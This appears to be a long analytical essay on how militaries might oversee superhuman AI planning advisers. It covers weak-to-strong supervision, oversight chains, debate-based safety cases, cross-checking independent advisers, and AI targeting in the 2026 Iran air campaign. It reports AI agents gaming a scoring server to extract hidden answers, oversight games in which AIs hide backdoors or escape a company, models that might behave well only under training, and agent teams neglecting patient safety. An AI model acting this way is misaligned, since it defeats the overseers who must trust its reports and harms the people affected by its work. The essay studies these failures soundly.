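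These successes may not carry over to military planning, because they come mostly from code, puzzles and mathematics, where an objection can usually be tested. As with debate, commanders can't test predictions about the enemy in time, and a critic rewarded for persuading a judge could learn to prefer objections that rest on such predictions. Critique helped AI judges most when the critic was much better than the judge. Commanders with superhuman advisers will often have critics much better than they are, so critique may help them, but they will also be less able to tell when the critic is wrong.

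For now, AI critics seem worth using on the parts of a plan that officers can check, as long as nobody treats a lack of objections as approval. If a well-tested critic finds no fault with a plan to use the widest crossing, the arrangements for lorries, fuel and timing are probably sound, but the commander still has to judge whether the enemy will move the guns.

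## Weak-to-strong supervision and chains of overseers

Debate, decomposition and critique try to make a plan easier to judge. Weak-to-strong supervision assumes that people will keep misjudging some plans, and tries to train a good adviser from their judgments anyway. Officers might grade ten thousand plans from past exercises, get many of the grades wrong, and still train an adviser that judges plans more reliably than they do. That adviser could then help train a stronger one. The training happens long before a battle, so the commander's forty minutes don't limit it. But it helps at the river only if what the adviser learned in peacetime still holds there.

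### How a student can outdo its teacher

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested the idea at OpenAI with a small language model in place of the human teacher. They trained the small model on correct answers to a task and had it label new examples. They then trained a much larger model, the student, on those labels, mistakes included. Finally, they trained another copy of the larger model on correct answers to see how well it could do with a perfect teacher. That score is the ceiling. Their measure of success is the "performance gap recovered", or PGR:

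PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher).

Suppose officers grade 70% of plans correctly, the adviser they train grades 85% correctly, and a copy trained on correct grades would reach 95%. The adviser has recovered 15 of a possible 25 points, so the performance gap recovered (PGR) is 0.6.

A student can outdo its teacher because it already knows a great deal, and the teacher's labels only have to show it which task to do. Careless mistakes are also hard to learn, because they have no pattern. But if every officer rejects every crossing under high ground, the rule that best fits their grades includes that prejudice. In the worst case, the student learns to predict what the teacher would say, even where it knows better. The army would then have an adviser that can find better plans but recommends the ones its officers like.

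In 2023 experiments on language tests, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap when its teacher was only about as capable as GPT-2, a far weaker model. The figure rose to nearly 80% when the training also rewarded GPT-4 for confidently contradicting the teacher. Larger students copied fewer of the teacher's errors than smaller ones. But when the student was far ahead of its teacher, its accuracy often rose early in training and then fell as it picked up the teacher's mistakes. Stopping training at the peak would again require an answer key.

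The students did worst at predicting which chatbot replies people prefer, the task most like grading plans, where they recovered only about 10% of the gap. Burns and colleagues also warn that their tests may have been too easy, because the students' training data already included a lot of human-level work of the same kind. Nobody has written superhuman battle plans to train a model on, so the ability to plan at that level may be harder to bring out.

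### Debate-assisted labels and AI researchers

Later work has improved on these results, though some of the gains are smaller than they look. In *Debate Helps Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang, Huang and Li (2025) had two copies of the stronger model debate each question. Four weaker models, together serving as the teacher, learned to label answers using the debate transcripts, and the student trained on the average of their labels. The share of the gap recovered rose from 44% to 77% on science questions, and it also rose on the other three tests.

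But the student's accuracy on the science questions rose only from 91.5% to 92.6%, because the teacher and the ceiling were close together. On a test of human preferences, the share of the gap recovered doubled from 35% to 70%. The teacher scored 48.8% and the ceiling was 50.8%, so even a perfectly taught student would do about as well as a coin toss. A defence ministry that is given a high PGR should also ask for the accuracy.

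In April 2026, Anthropic reported that it had used AI agents to research weak-to-strong supervision. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, reports that two human researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and recovered 23% of the gap on a test of chat preferences. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6, which shared findings on a forum, then recovered 97% in five days. They used 800 agent-hours in total, at a cost of about $18,000.

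The methods didn't always work on other tasks or models. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best one recovered 94% of the gap in mathematics but 47% in coding, and the second best made coding results worse. When the team tried one of the methods on Claude Sonnet 4, a much larger commercial model, the improvement was too small to distinguish from noise.

The agents could also submit answers to a scoring server as often as they liked. Some worked out the hidden answers by changing one prediction at a time and checking whether the score rose. On the mathematics problems, one agent noticed that the most common answer was usually right and ignored the teacher. The researchers caught and disqualified these entries. An army could set up a similar server that runs a battle simulator, and its AI researchers might make fast progress. But they could easily end up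 with methods that exploit the simulator, which is a form of judge hacking.

### Passing trust up a chain

If a weak teacher does best with a student only slightly ahead of it, several small steps might work better than one large one. People would supervise an AI a little more capable than they are, that AI would supervise a slightly better one, and so on up to the adviser. Burns and colleagues tried this by passing labels through models of intermediate size. It helped with chess puzzles, where students with much weaker teachers had recovered little of the gap. It helped only slightly on language tests and not at all on chatbot preferences.

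By August 2026, Anthropic had tested one link of such a chain on its own commercial models. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had Claude Sonnet 5 try to improve the behaviour of an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that hadn't yet received most of its safety training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet tried more than 50 sets of training examples meant to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception and flattery. The best set closed 65% of the gap between the early version's safety score and a perfect score, compared with 72% for the fully trained version that Anthropic released. Anthropic suggests that future models might align their stronger successors directly.

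This is the most realistic test of a link so far, but the two models were close in capability. Sonnet scored 156 on a broad index and Opus 158. Sonnet also relied on an automated audit to score each attempt, so it could fix only the failures that the audit measured. Chen and colleagues point out that new or rare failures have no such test. They also didn't check whether the improvements survive extensive further training on other tasks, which a defence ministry would probably do to turn a commercial model into a military adviser.

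### The odds that a chain holds

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, put numbers on chains like this. They treat each link as a game between an overseer and an AI that is trying to get past it. Both players have an Elo rating, the system used in chess, in which a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one. If the overseer's rating is *O* and the AI's is *A*, the overseer wins with probability

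*p* = 1 / (1 + 10^((*A* − *O*)/400)).

A chain holds only if every link does. If the links are independent, the chance that a chain of *n* links holds is the product

*P*(*n*) = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ.

The researchers rated language models by having them play four games against each other. From the results, they estimated how often oversight would succeed if the final AI were 400 points more capable in general than the first overseer. These estimates assume the best number of links for each game:

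| Game | What the AI tries to do | Success of oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Argue a judge into choosing the wrong answer | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Avoid detection by a group that votes on whom to expel | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Hide a deliberate fault in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Escape from the company that is developing it | 9.4% |

Debate looks best by a wide margin, but a judge would be right 50% of the time by tossing a coin. In Wargames, one AI tries to escape from a fictional company called OpenMind, a second AI tries to stop it, and a third narrates five months of events and decides whether the first escaped. Despite its name, the game contains no battle, so the 9.4% isn't an estimate of how well anyone would oversee a military plan.

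All four figures are also extrapolations, because the models' general ability spanned only 274 points on a public leaderboard and the researchers had to extend their trend lines to reach a gap of 400. The researchers only told the AIs to be deceptive, and did no training between links. A post by the same team, also called *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, adds that success falls quickly towards zero beyond a gap of about 1,000 points, although in Debate the judge can always decide by flipping a coin.

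The formula is more useful for showing when a chain helps. Suppose the final AI is 400 points more capable than the first overseer, and each point of general ability adds one point of skill at the game for either side. Suppose also that the game favours the overseer, who has a 600-point head start and would beat an equally capable AI 97% of the time. If the chain has *n* equal steps, it holds with probability

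*P*(*n*) = [1 + 10^((400/*n* − 600)/400)]^(−*n*).

The table compares this case with two others, one with no head start and one with a wider gap:

| Number of steps | 400-point gap, 600-point head start | 400-point gap, no head start | 1,000-point gap, 600-point head start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76% | 9% | 9% |
| 2 | 83% | 6% | 41% |
| 3 | 82% | 3% | 56% |
| 6 | 76% | 0.4% | 62% |

In the first case, a single overseer leads the final AI by 200 points and wins 76% of the time. With two steps, each overseer leads by 400 points and wins 91% of the time, so both win 83% of the time. With three steps, each overseer wins even more often, but all three must win, and the chance of that is slightly below 83%.

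Without a head start, shorter steps don't help the overseers. The AI will still probably win at each step, and the overseers now have to win both. Across a 400-point gap, two steps give the overseers better odds than one only if the head start is more than about 174 points.

Adding overseers to a military adviser helps only on questions where an overseer would easily beat an AI of equal ability. Checking fuel is probably one of these, since the overseer can use ordinary software and the adviser can't dispute the result. An overseer judging whether an enemy general will move the guns may have no advantage, and a longer chain would then be worse than a short one.

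### Shared blind spots and hidden mistakes

Real links may not be independent. *Beyond Single-Agent Safety* (2025) warns that AI overseers built like the models they watch can inherit their biases and fail together. This could make a chain hold more often than it would with independent links. If the two links in the first example always failed on the same occasions, the chain would hold 91% of the time instead of 83%. But adding a second overseer to each link would do little to strengthen the chain if both overseers missed the same problems.

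The overall chance of failure grows with each repetition. Suppose a ministry replaces its adviser every year, each time using a new two-step chain that has an 83% chance of holding, and nobody can detect or undo a failure. By the fourth replacement, the chance that every chain has held is below half.

A chain can also hide how weak its lower links are. *Minimal Oversight* (2026) simulates a series of AI systems in which each passes corrected work to the next. As the series grew longer, the corrected work increasingly overstated the ability of the systems that produced it. The simulation shares its assumptions with the theory it tested, so it is weak evidence about real chains. But this could easily happen in a headquarters. If overseers correct every faulty fuel estimate before the commander sees it, the adviser will seem never to get fuel wrong until jamming cuts off the overseers. A staff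 could guard against this by keeping the adviser's uncorrected drafts and scoring those too.

### What peacetime supervision proves about war

In peacetime, graders have time to build a record of how often the adviser's plans are good. If officers examine 300 randomly chosen exercise plans and find no serious mistake, they can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of such plans contain one. This is useful evidence, but only about plans for the kinds of situations the exercises covered.

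War puts the adviser in unfamiliar situations. Suppose 1% of its plans are bad in familiar situations and 30% in unfamiliar ones. If the exercises include only familiar situations, 99% of its plans in them will be good. In a war where 40% of situations are unfamiliar, only about 87% will be good. No amount of extra grading would have revealed this drop, because the exercises never included unfamiliar situations.

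The drop also changes whether the commander should review plans or approve them all. Suppose a commander accepts 95% of good plans and catches 60% of bad ones. In the exercises, this commander is right 95% of the time, while approving everything would be right 99% of the time. In the war, the same commander is right about 91% of the time, compared with 87% for approving everything. An army could therefore learn from years of honestly run exercises that human review does more harm than good, and abandon it just before it becomes valuable.

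An army could better judge how an adviser copes with surprise by testing it on situations held back from training. It might train the adviser on river crossings in Europe and test it on a retreat through a desert, against officers free to invent their own tactics. Such a test can reveal a large drop in performance, as when the AI researchers' best method fell from 97% on chat to 47% on coding. A bad result would be a good reason to distrust the adviser in war, but a good result would be weaker evidence for trusting it, because the next war may differ from the training exercises more than the desert test did.

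The commander couldn't tell from even a perfect peacetime record whether the plan for this river is one of the bad ones. In *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, a person accepts an AI's answer only if that answer passes checks, each with a limited chance of letting a false claim through. Peacetime supervision gives the commander a better estimate of *p*, the share of the adviser's plans that are good, and perhaps a better adviser, but no such checks on an individual plan.

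### When one error is a disaster

If war differs from training, engineers could keep training the adviser while the army uses it. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) relies on continued training in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. Its example is an AI that does research for an AI company in a data centre with no outside connection. Engineers first train the AI through debate until it plays about as well as it can. If the debate rewards honesty, it should then give wrong answers only rarely. Continued training keeps errors rare during use, and the few that remain are tolerable in this setting.

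The last two steps need what the researchers call a low-stakes setting, in which a small number of bad decisions can do only a small amount of damage. Let *ρ* be the most that any one decision can cost, and *k* the number of decisions the AI makes before engineers can retrain it. Stakes are low when *ρk* is small compared with everything at stake. With a perfect training objective, the AI's total shortfall over *T* decisions, compared with an AI that always does what its users want, would then grow roughly in line with

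*ρk*√*T*.

The average shortfall per decision halves each time the number of decisions quadruples. The AI learns from its mistakes and does little harm while learning.

Some military work fits this description. Suppose an adviser routes 10,000 lorryloads of supplies during a campaign, its worst possible mistake loses one load, and engineers retrain it after every 200 decisions. Then *ρk* is 200 loads, or 2% of the total, and the army can tolerate the losses while the adviser learns on the job. But at the river, a single decision could lose the division. Since *k* can't be less than one, *ρk* is as large as everything at stake, however often the engineers retrain the adviser.

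A low error rate doesn't solve this. Buhl and colleagues ask how many bad actions it would take to cause an unacceptable outcome, and conservatively assume that every error does as much harm as possible. Suppose an adviser makes 1,000 decisions, each with an independent 0.5% chance of error, so it makes about five errors on average. The chance of a disaster is less than one in a million if it takes twenty errors to cause one, but over 99% if it takes only one error.

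They accept that their argument breaks down when stakes are high. Retraining after a disaster comes too late, and an AI that behaved well in training only because it recognised the training could wait to misbehave until a decision that matters. They also leave out questions that involve value judgments, which commanders face all the time, such as whether to accept a four-hour delay or fire artillery on a town. Even for the research AI, they don't think anyone can yet make a strong version of the argument.

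Supply forecasts, maintenance schedules and routine drone patrols are mostly low-stakes, because mistakes show up quickly and the staff can correct them. Committing the only reserve is high-stakes, and so is striking a site whose destruction could widen the war. Target lists are harder to classify. One wrong building among a thousand targets may hardly affect the campaign, so a planner who counts only military losses could call the decision low-stakes, even though nobody can undo the harm to the people inside.

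Buhl and colleagues tentatively suggest applying the continued training to candidate actions before the AI carries any out. At the river, the adviser might propose dozens of plans, other AIs would debate each one, and the adviser would learn from the verdicts before recommending anything. They think this could help keep errors rare, but it wouldn't fully solve the problem, because one remaining error may be enough. The process would also take up part of the forty minutes.

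Commanders can sometimes lower the stakes themselves. The division could send a single company across first and commit the rest only if the enemy's guns stay where the adviser predicted. If the plan was bad, the army would then lose a company instead of a division. But the first boats would show the enemy where the crossing is, and the widest site may be the right choice only while the enemy doesn't expect it.

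## A proposal by two US Army authors to cross-check independent AI advisers

Training an adviser in peacetime can't show that its plan for one particular river is sound, and checking that plan by debate or critique takes time the commander may not have. As a faster check, *Alien Oracles* (Hill and Blair, 2025) proposes giving the same problem to several separately built AI advisers and seeing whether they reach the same answer. Andrew Hill holds a chair of management at the US Army War College, and Dustin Blair is an Army officer and chief of fires at Army Cyber Command. They write that the views are their own, not those of the Army or the Department of Defense.

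### Grant at Vicksburg

In 1863, Ulysses Grant's campaign against the Confederate city of Vicksburg had stalled. Grant decided to abandon his supply lines, march the Union army between two enemy forces and attack the city from the rear. William Sherman, one of his senior generals, predicted defeat and thought an enemy would gladly manoeuvre for a year to get Grant into such a position. Sherman followed orders anyway, and Vicksburg fell.

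Hill and Blair expect advanced AI to recommend plans that look as reckless as Grant's did and work just as well. An AI can examine far more possibilities than a staff can, and it can learn by playing against itself instead of copying what officers already do. Hill and Blair argue that its plans will be harder to understand the more creative they are. One of their examples is Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played against the champion Lee Sedol. Experts thought the move was a mistake, but it proved pivotal.

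Asking the AI to explain itself may not help, because it can give plausible, comforting reasons that have little to do with how it reached the plan. Commanders in a hurry can't tell a true explanation from a false one, so they must either act on advice they don't understand or reject it and risk losing to an enemy who accepts such advice.

The examples support only part of this. Sherman seems to have understood Grant's plan but disagreed about the risk, so Vicksburg is better evidence that good officers can reject good plans than that good plans can't be explained. It is also a single success, and judging how often a commander should accept a plan that looks reckless would require counting the ones that failed. Move 37 fits the argument better, but in Go, unlike in war, the rules are fixed and both players can see the whole board.

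### Two gates borrowed from the artillery

Hill and Blair would put two automatic checks, which they call gates, between the advisers and the commander. Under "calibration by consensus", several advisers, perhaps with different algorithms or training data, work on the same problem, and a plan is trusted if they converge on it.

The proposal copies a practice from field artillery, where gunners fire only when independent calculations match. The *Battery or Platoon Fire Direction Center SOP*, an appendix to the American gunnery manual, sets out the routine. Two soldiers plot the target on separate charts. One announces the range, and the other answers "check" if the range on the second chart is within 30 metres of it or "hold" if not. They then compare the direction of fire, with a tolerance of about a sixth of a degree. After a "hold", the section chief inspects the charts and decides which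 figure to use.

Firing data have a right answer and an agreed tolerance, but plans usually have neither. Hill and Blair ask for "congruent" outputs without saying how alike two plans must be. Two advisers might both choose the widest crossing while one sends the armoured reserve away and the other keeps it close. These plans would pass if choosing the same site were enough, but hardly any plans would pass if every detail had to match.

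Under "calibration by disagreement", a human steps in when the advisers conflict and looks for a hidden bias, faulty data or strange behaviour by one of the AIs. The method is modelled on how gunners adjust their fire. They expect the first rounds to miss, and an observer helps them correct their aim. The observer can see how far a shell landed from its target, but a conflict between two plans doesn't show how far off either plan is.

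The gates require much less of the commander than debate does, because the advisers work separately and nobody has to judge between them when they agree. This is faster, and it gives the advisers no chance to use the rhetorical tricks that swayed judges in Liu and colleagues' experiment. But no adviser is rewarded for exposing an error that they all share. When the advisers disagree, the commander has to choose between two conflicting answers, like a judge at the start of a debate. A headquarters could sensibly use the gates to decide which plans to debate.

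### When two advisers make the same mistake

Consensus is valuable only if the advisers make different mistakes. Suppose two advisers answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether the far bank will bear tanks, and each is wrong 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, they are both right in 81% of cases and both wrong in 1%. They therefore agree 82% of the time, and only 1.2% of those agreements are wrong.

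Now suppose that 5% of all cases fool every adviser, perhaps because the enemy has planted a false report, while each adviser is still wrong 10% of the time overall:

| | Errors independent | 5% of cases fool everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Two advisers agree | 82% of cases | 91% of cases |
| They are wrong when they agree | 1.2% | 5.8% |
| Three advisers all agree | 73% of cases | 86% of cases |
| They are wrong when they all agree | 0.1% | 5.8% |

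With shared errors, agreement is nearly five times as likely to be wrong, and a third adviser doesn't help. The advisers also agree more often, so a staff that counted disagreements would think the system had improved. In general, if each adviser is wrong in a share *q* of cases and both are wrong in a share *b*, the share of their agreements that is wrong is

*b* / (1 − 2*q* + 2*b*).

Artillery has the same weakness, because both soldiers plot the target location that the observer reported. SRI's *Illustrative Risks to the Public*, a long list of computer-related failures, includes a friendly-fire incident in which a special forces team changed the battery in a GPS device and the device reset the target to its own location. Two soldiers plotting that location would have agreed with each other. Another entry describes US artillery software that treated an unspecified altitude as zero, with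 fatal results in training, and a second copy of the program would have made the same error.

Buying advisers from different companies may not do much to stop them making the same errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, studied more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, pairs of models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when their makers and designs differed. The most accurate advisers, which an army would most want to buy, may therefore be the least able to check each other.

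*Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) likewise found that using an auditor from a different model family did not reduce shared errors. Pairing a model that was reluctant to give verdicts with a decisive one seemed to help more, but the experiment compared only six arrangements.

Forecasts are closer to what a commander needs. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google for the probability of 568 events whose outcomes were already known. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means perfectly matched. Spiro gives 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for human forecasters, but that range comes from other research, and the models are now old. Some of the correlation is also unavoidable, because a surprising event makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction. It would still matter in the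 river example, because if the enemy general does something surprising, all the advisers will probably be wrong together.

Adding more advisers helps very little when their errors are this closely related. If the errors in *n* estimates have a correlation of *r*, averaging them is worth as much as averaging

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

independent estimates. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) measured a correlation of 0.591 between different models' rough numerical estimates. At that level, thirty answers are worth about 1.65 independent ones.

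Voting has disappointed for the same reason. In *SLMJURY* (June 2026), Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava had sixteen small models judge whether answers were correct, with the right answer supplied for reference. They then formed every possible jury of three from the five best judges. The best jury was right 89.61% of the time and the best single judge 89.55%, a gain well within the margin of error. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of fifteen models scored 84.3%, while the best model alone scored 90.5%.

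Hill and Blair's gate could do better than these votes because it refers disagreements to a human, whereas a vote usually returns an answer even when the models are split. The benefit depends on how accurately the human settles those disagreements. If two independent advisers are each right 90% of the time, they are both right on 81% of yes-or-no calls and disagree on 18%. A commander who settled the disagreements as accurately as the volunteers in Carro and colleagues' debates (57.6%) would raise overall accuracy to 91.4%, barely above that of one adviser alone. A commander as accurate as Khan and colleagues' judges (88%) would raise it to 96.8%.

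None of these studies tested military plans, so an army would have to test for itself whether its advisers' errors are independent. It could give 1,000 yes-or-no questions with known answers to two advisers that are each wrong 10% of the time. Both should be wrong on the same ten or so questions if their errors are independent, and on about 53 in the example with shared errors. The army could also give the advisers different information, such as drone pictures for one and radio intercepts for the other. Each would have less information and make more mistakes on its own, but the same false report would be less likely to mislead both.

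### AI teams that leave the checking to others

People in a group sometimes fail to act because each assumes that somebody else will. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility, and Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, found something like it in teams of AI agents. In one task, an AI working alone or a team of nine copies (a manager and eight programmers) built software to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, which can kill. Their instructions were to catch at least 95% of cases and to keep costs low. They couldn't meet both goals, so they had to choose between them.

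With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five Anthropic models tested, the team's software had a sepsis detection rate about 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two of the other models and 5 points or less for the remaining two. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five, at 3 points. A ministry therefore couldn't predict a team's behavior from the model's capability.

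Teams tested the finished sepsis software less often than single agents did, noticed harm less often, and were less likely to fix the harm they noticed. Together these differences accounted for about 84% of the gap, though they explained the news results much less well. Having agents review one another's work didn't reliably help, even with instructions to look for safety problems. The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write down the safety requirements and make one agent responsible for the safety of the whole system, with authority to change any part of it.

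Hill and Blair's advisers would each work on the whole problem, so they would have less reason than these programmers to leave a fault to someone else. But any one adviser may itself be a team of agents, and an adviser trained to expect a cross-check might do less checking of its own, as might the commander. Applying Srinivasan and colleagues' remedy here would probably mean giving one officer or AI explicit responsibility for the safety of the whole plan, including anything the advisers failed to mention. The teams in their study all consisted of copies of a single Claude model, so a mixed team might behave differently.

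### Would the gates have stopped Grant?

If Grant had needed Sherman's independent agreement, the plan for Vicksburg would have failed the consensus gate and gone to a human for scrutiny. A human with Sherman's training might well have rejected it. Hill and Blair say that Sherman knew and trusted Grant. That trust came from Sherman's experience of Grant, not from finding that several generals had reached the same plan.

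The gates could filter out many such plans. Suppose a problem has a brilliant but strange solution, and each of two advisers independently finds it 30% of the time and otherwise recommends the same conventional plan. Both recommend the brilliant plan in 9% of cases, whereas a single adviser would have recommended it in 30%. Both recommend the conventional plan in 49% of cases. In the other 42%, the commander has to choose between a conventional plan and a strange one, which is the dilemma the gates were supposed to resolve.

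Voting sometimes overrules a correct minority. For 98.4% of the questions in the Colombian law test, at least one of the fifteen models had the right answer, so on about 14% of the questions some model was right and the majority was not, although a few of those right answers may have been lucky guesses. SRI's list also includes a V-22 Osprey aircraft that crashed after an assembly error reversed the polarity of a gyroscope. According to the list, the correct sensor was outvoted.

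The army could instead ask the second adviser to assess the first one's plan, since recognising a good plan may be easier than inventing it. But when Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade other models, the grading model underrated those more accurate than itself, because it marked a right answer as wrong whenever its own answer to the question was wrong. A weaker second adviser could reject the better plan for the same reason.

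Equally strong advisers would be more likely to agree on a brilliant plan, just as several top Go programs might all choose Move 37. But similar advisers will also share more mistakes. Making them less alike exposes more of those mistakes but also delays more brilliant plans. The gates therefore look most useful when the right answer is likely to be conventional, as with fuel and firing data, and least useful for plans like Grant's.

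### When only an AI is fast enough to oversee an AI

Hill and Blair want the gates to run at machine speed, so that only plans that survive the cross-checks reach the commander. Davidovic (2026), in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?*, argues that oversight of this kind moves human judgment away from the decision that matters. The paper is about AI agents built on language models that combine battlefield data and help manage lethal operations. These agents decide which sensors to consult, which reports to believe and when to ask a human. Nobody could follow all this in real time, so any overseer fast enough would be another AI making its own interpretations. The human would then be judging whether the AIs were working properly rather than whether to attack a particular target.

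Davidovic's test is whether human judgment helps to explain the outcome. A police officer might tell a prosecutor that someone resembling the accused was near the scene and that the accused owns the right type of gun, but leave out a video that proves an alibi. If the prosecutor then signs the charges, an innocent person is charged mainly because of what the officer left out. Similarly, a commander might approve the widest crossing because three advisers agreed on it, when the outcome depended on a report that all three had ignored.

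One reply is that commanders already rely on staffs they can't fully check. Intelligence officers, for example, have always decided which reports a general sees. Davidovic's own example gives this reply some support, because the prosecutor's judgment counts for little even though the police officer is human. If control required checking everything, no general with a large army would ever have had it. A commander can reasonably rely on advisers, human or artificial, whose past advice has proved sound.

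But when a staff officer leaves out a report, the army can question, retrain or punish that officer, whereas when an AI leaves one out, there may be nobody who made the decision. Human mistakes are also more likely to stay local. An intelligence officer who misreads a river misleads one division, while an AI adviser installed in every headquarters could make the same mistake in all of them at once. A general's staff experience is also less help in predicting what an AI will leave out.

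Davidovic considers a ban on these agents unrealistic and leaves open whether human oversight of the AI overseers could be enough. The paper recommends limits on how far human judgment may be from the outcome, and some control rules that no language model interprets. The gates could include such rules, with officers deciding which advisers take part, what information each one sees and how closely their plans must match, and ordinary software enforcing those choices. This would give people real control over how a headquarters takes advice. But officers would make those choices in advance, for plans in general, and at the river the commander might have little basis for judging the plan beyond the advisers' agreement.

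## The 2026 Iran air campaign and the time available for review

Officers can follow a debate or check an objection only if they have time, and they seemed to have almost none in the US-Israeli war on Iran. In the first 24 hours of the war, which began on 28 February 2026, US forces struck more than 1,000 targets. Their staffs used the Maven Smart System, software from the data company Palantir that helps find targets and plan attacks. One strike destroyed a school in the town of Minab and killed more than 150 people, most of them children.

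### What the software did and what people did

Maven combines drone video, satellite images, radar, intercepted signals and documents on a single map, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* Computer-vision models mark possible targets, and people check the labels. When a user picks a target, the software can rank the aircraft and weapons that could hit it. A language model, Anthropic's Claude at the start of the war, lets staff ask about the data in ordinary language. Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (2026) adds that Claude ranked targets by strategic importance and drafted legal justifications for strikes.

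People gave the final approval. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads US Central Command and oversaw the campaign, said in March that humans would always decide what to shoot and when. In the same statement, reported in DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran*, he said AI could do in seconds work that once took hours or days.

Much of the gain comes from gathering data faster. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first directed Project Maven, estimates that staffs used to spend 97% of their time collecting information and 3% analysing it. CSIS reports that in exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 people using Maven matched a targeting cell of more than 2,000 people from the 2003 Iraq war. A headquarters could use the time saved to examine each target more closely or to strike more targets. The number of targets struck on the first day was about ten times what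 had been possible before Maven.

### The strike on the school in Minab

The most detailed official findings so far come from a UN fact-finding mission, which said in September that there were reasonable grounds to believe that US forces had struck the school and that the attack was a war crime. According to The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, the mission found that the US had relied on intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the school, without adequately verifying it. The mission found no evidence that anyone was using the school for military purposes.

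The Pentagon had still not released its own findings on 26 November, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). Cooper told Congress in May that the investigation was near its end, and called it "complex" because the school stood on an active cruise missile base (Stewart and Zengerle, 2026). What is known about mistakes inside the command therefore comes from unnamed officials.

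The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation, gives the fullest version of their account. The school's land had once been part of a military compound, and the targeting database still listed it that way. Commercial satellite images show that walls separated the school from the base by 2017, and a 2018 image shows a soccer pitch and brightly painted walls. One analyst noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system that wasn't connected to the main database. The old entry went into Maven, which listed the site as a recommended target for the first day.

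Officials also told Bloomberg that some staff had expected Maven to flag stale intelligence, though it isn't clear why. Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of Defense, had dismantled most of the Pentagon's civilian-harm units. The cuts reduced Central Command's team from ten people to one, and nobody from that team reviewed the site. *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (Cohen, CNN) describes a more deliberate failure. Its sources say that databases did warn that intelligence on possible targets was badly out of date, and that senior commanders bypassed the warnings for "expediency".

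Palantir says it isn't responsible for the underlying data or for spotting faults in the intelligence, and that there is no evidence its software was to blame. In an interview carried by MyJoyOnline, the BBC asked Louis Mosley, who runs Palantir's British and European business, whether hurried commanders might have officers rubber-stamp Maven's output. Mosley said that was a question for Palantir's military customers.

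Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that the company didn't know exactly how the military had used its models, but that he thought a human had made the final decision. The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (2026) points out that these statements are hard to reconcile. An Anthropic official also told Defense One that the company had not validated its model for compiling target lists (*The real danger of military AI isn't killer robots*).

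No published evidence shows that a language model picked the school. Former military officials blame people and outdated data. Hurried crews have also made deadly mistakes without AI. In 1988, the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people.

### A thousand targets in a day

A commentary in War on the Rocks calculates that a thousand strikes in 24 hours leaves about 86 seconds for each decision. That would be the limit if one person judged every target in turn, but a headquarters can have many people judging at once. If each target needs 15 minutes of human attention, the day's list takes 250 hours of work, and the number of judges on duty at any moment is

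targets per hour × hours per target = 41.7 × 0.25 ≈ 10.4.

With eight-hour shifts, that comes to about 31 people. If a lawyer, an imagery analyst and a specialist in civilian harm each spent 15 minutes on every target, the reviews would take about 94 people. Those specialists may be scarce, but the US had about 50,000 service members in the region.

Reviewers could also do most of this work before a war, because buildings don't move. Working twelve hours a day, the ten original members of Central Command's civilian-harm team could have reviewed 1,000 targets in just over two days at 15 minutes per target. The one member who remained would have needed about three weeks. A proper review, which includes mapping the civilians nearby and looking for less dangerous ways to strike, may take far longer. At four hours per target, ten people would need about a month and one person about eleven months.

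The White House's demand for an overwhelming first blow shortened the time for finalising targets, so the staff may not have had a month. But the school had been visible on satellite images for years. In a letter to Hegseth, Senator Tim Kaine (2026) wrote that the military had kept revalidating the site as a legitimate target after the analyst raised concerns. An early review can go out of date too, so someone would have to check the site again shortly before the strike. Comparing a new satellite image with the last one would be much quicker than starting over.

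Even an unreliable review could be worth the effort. If one target in 1,000 is a school and reviewers catch half of these errors, they work 500 hours for each school they spare. Suppose they also wrongly hold back 5% of the valid targets, or about 50 on the first day. If those are fixed buildings, commanders can usually strike them the next day, after a second check. The delay matters more if the building is a command post directing missile attacks.

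### Targets that won't wait

Adding more officers doesn't by itself shorten the review of any single target. Suppose a missile launcher stops in the open for 20 minutes, and it takes 12 minutes to find it and get a weapon there. That leaves eight minutes for review, so a 15-minute review won't fit, even with a hundred officers free. One officer could study the launcher while another checks the buildings nearby, which would save some time, but someone still has to combine their answers and decide.

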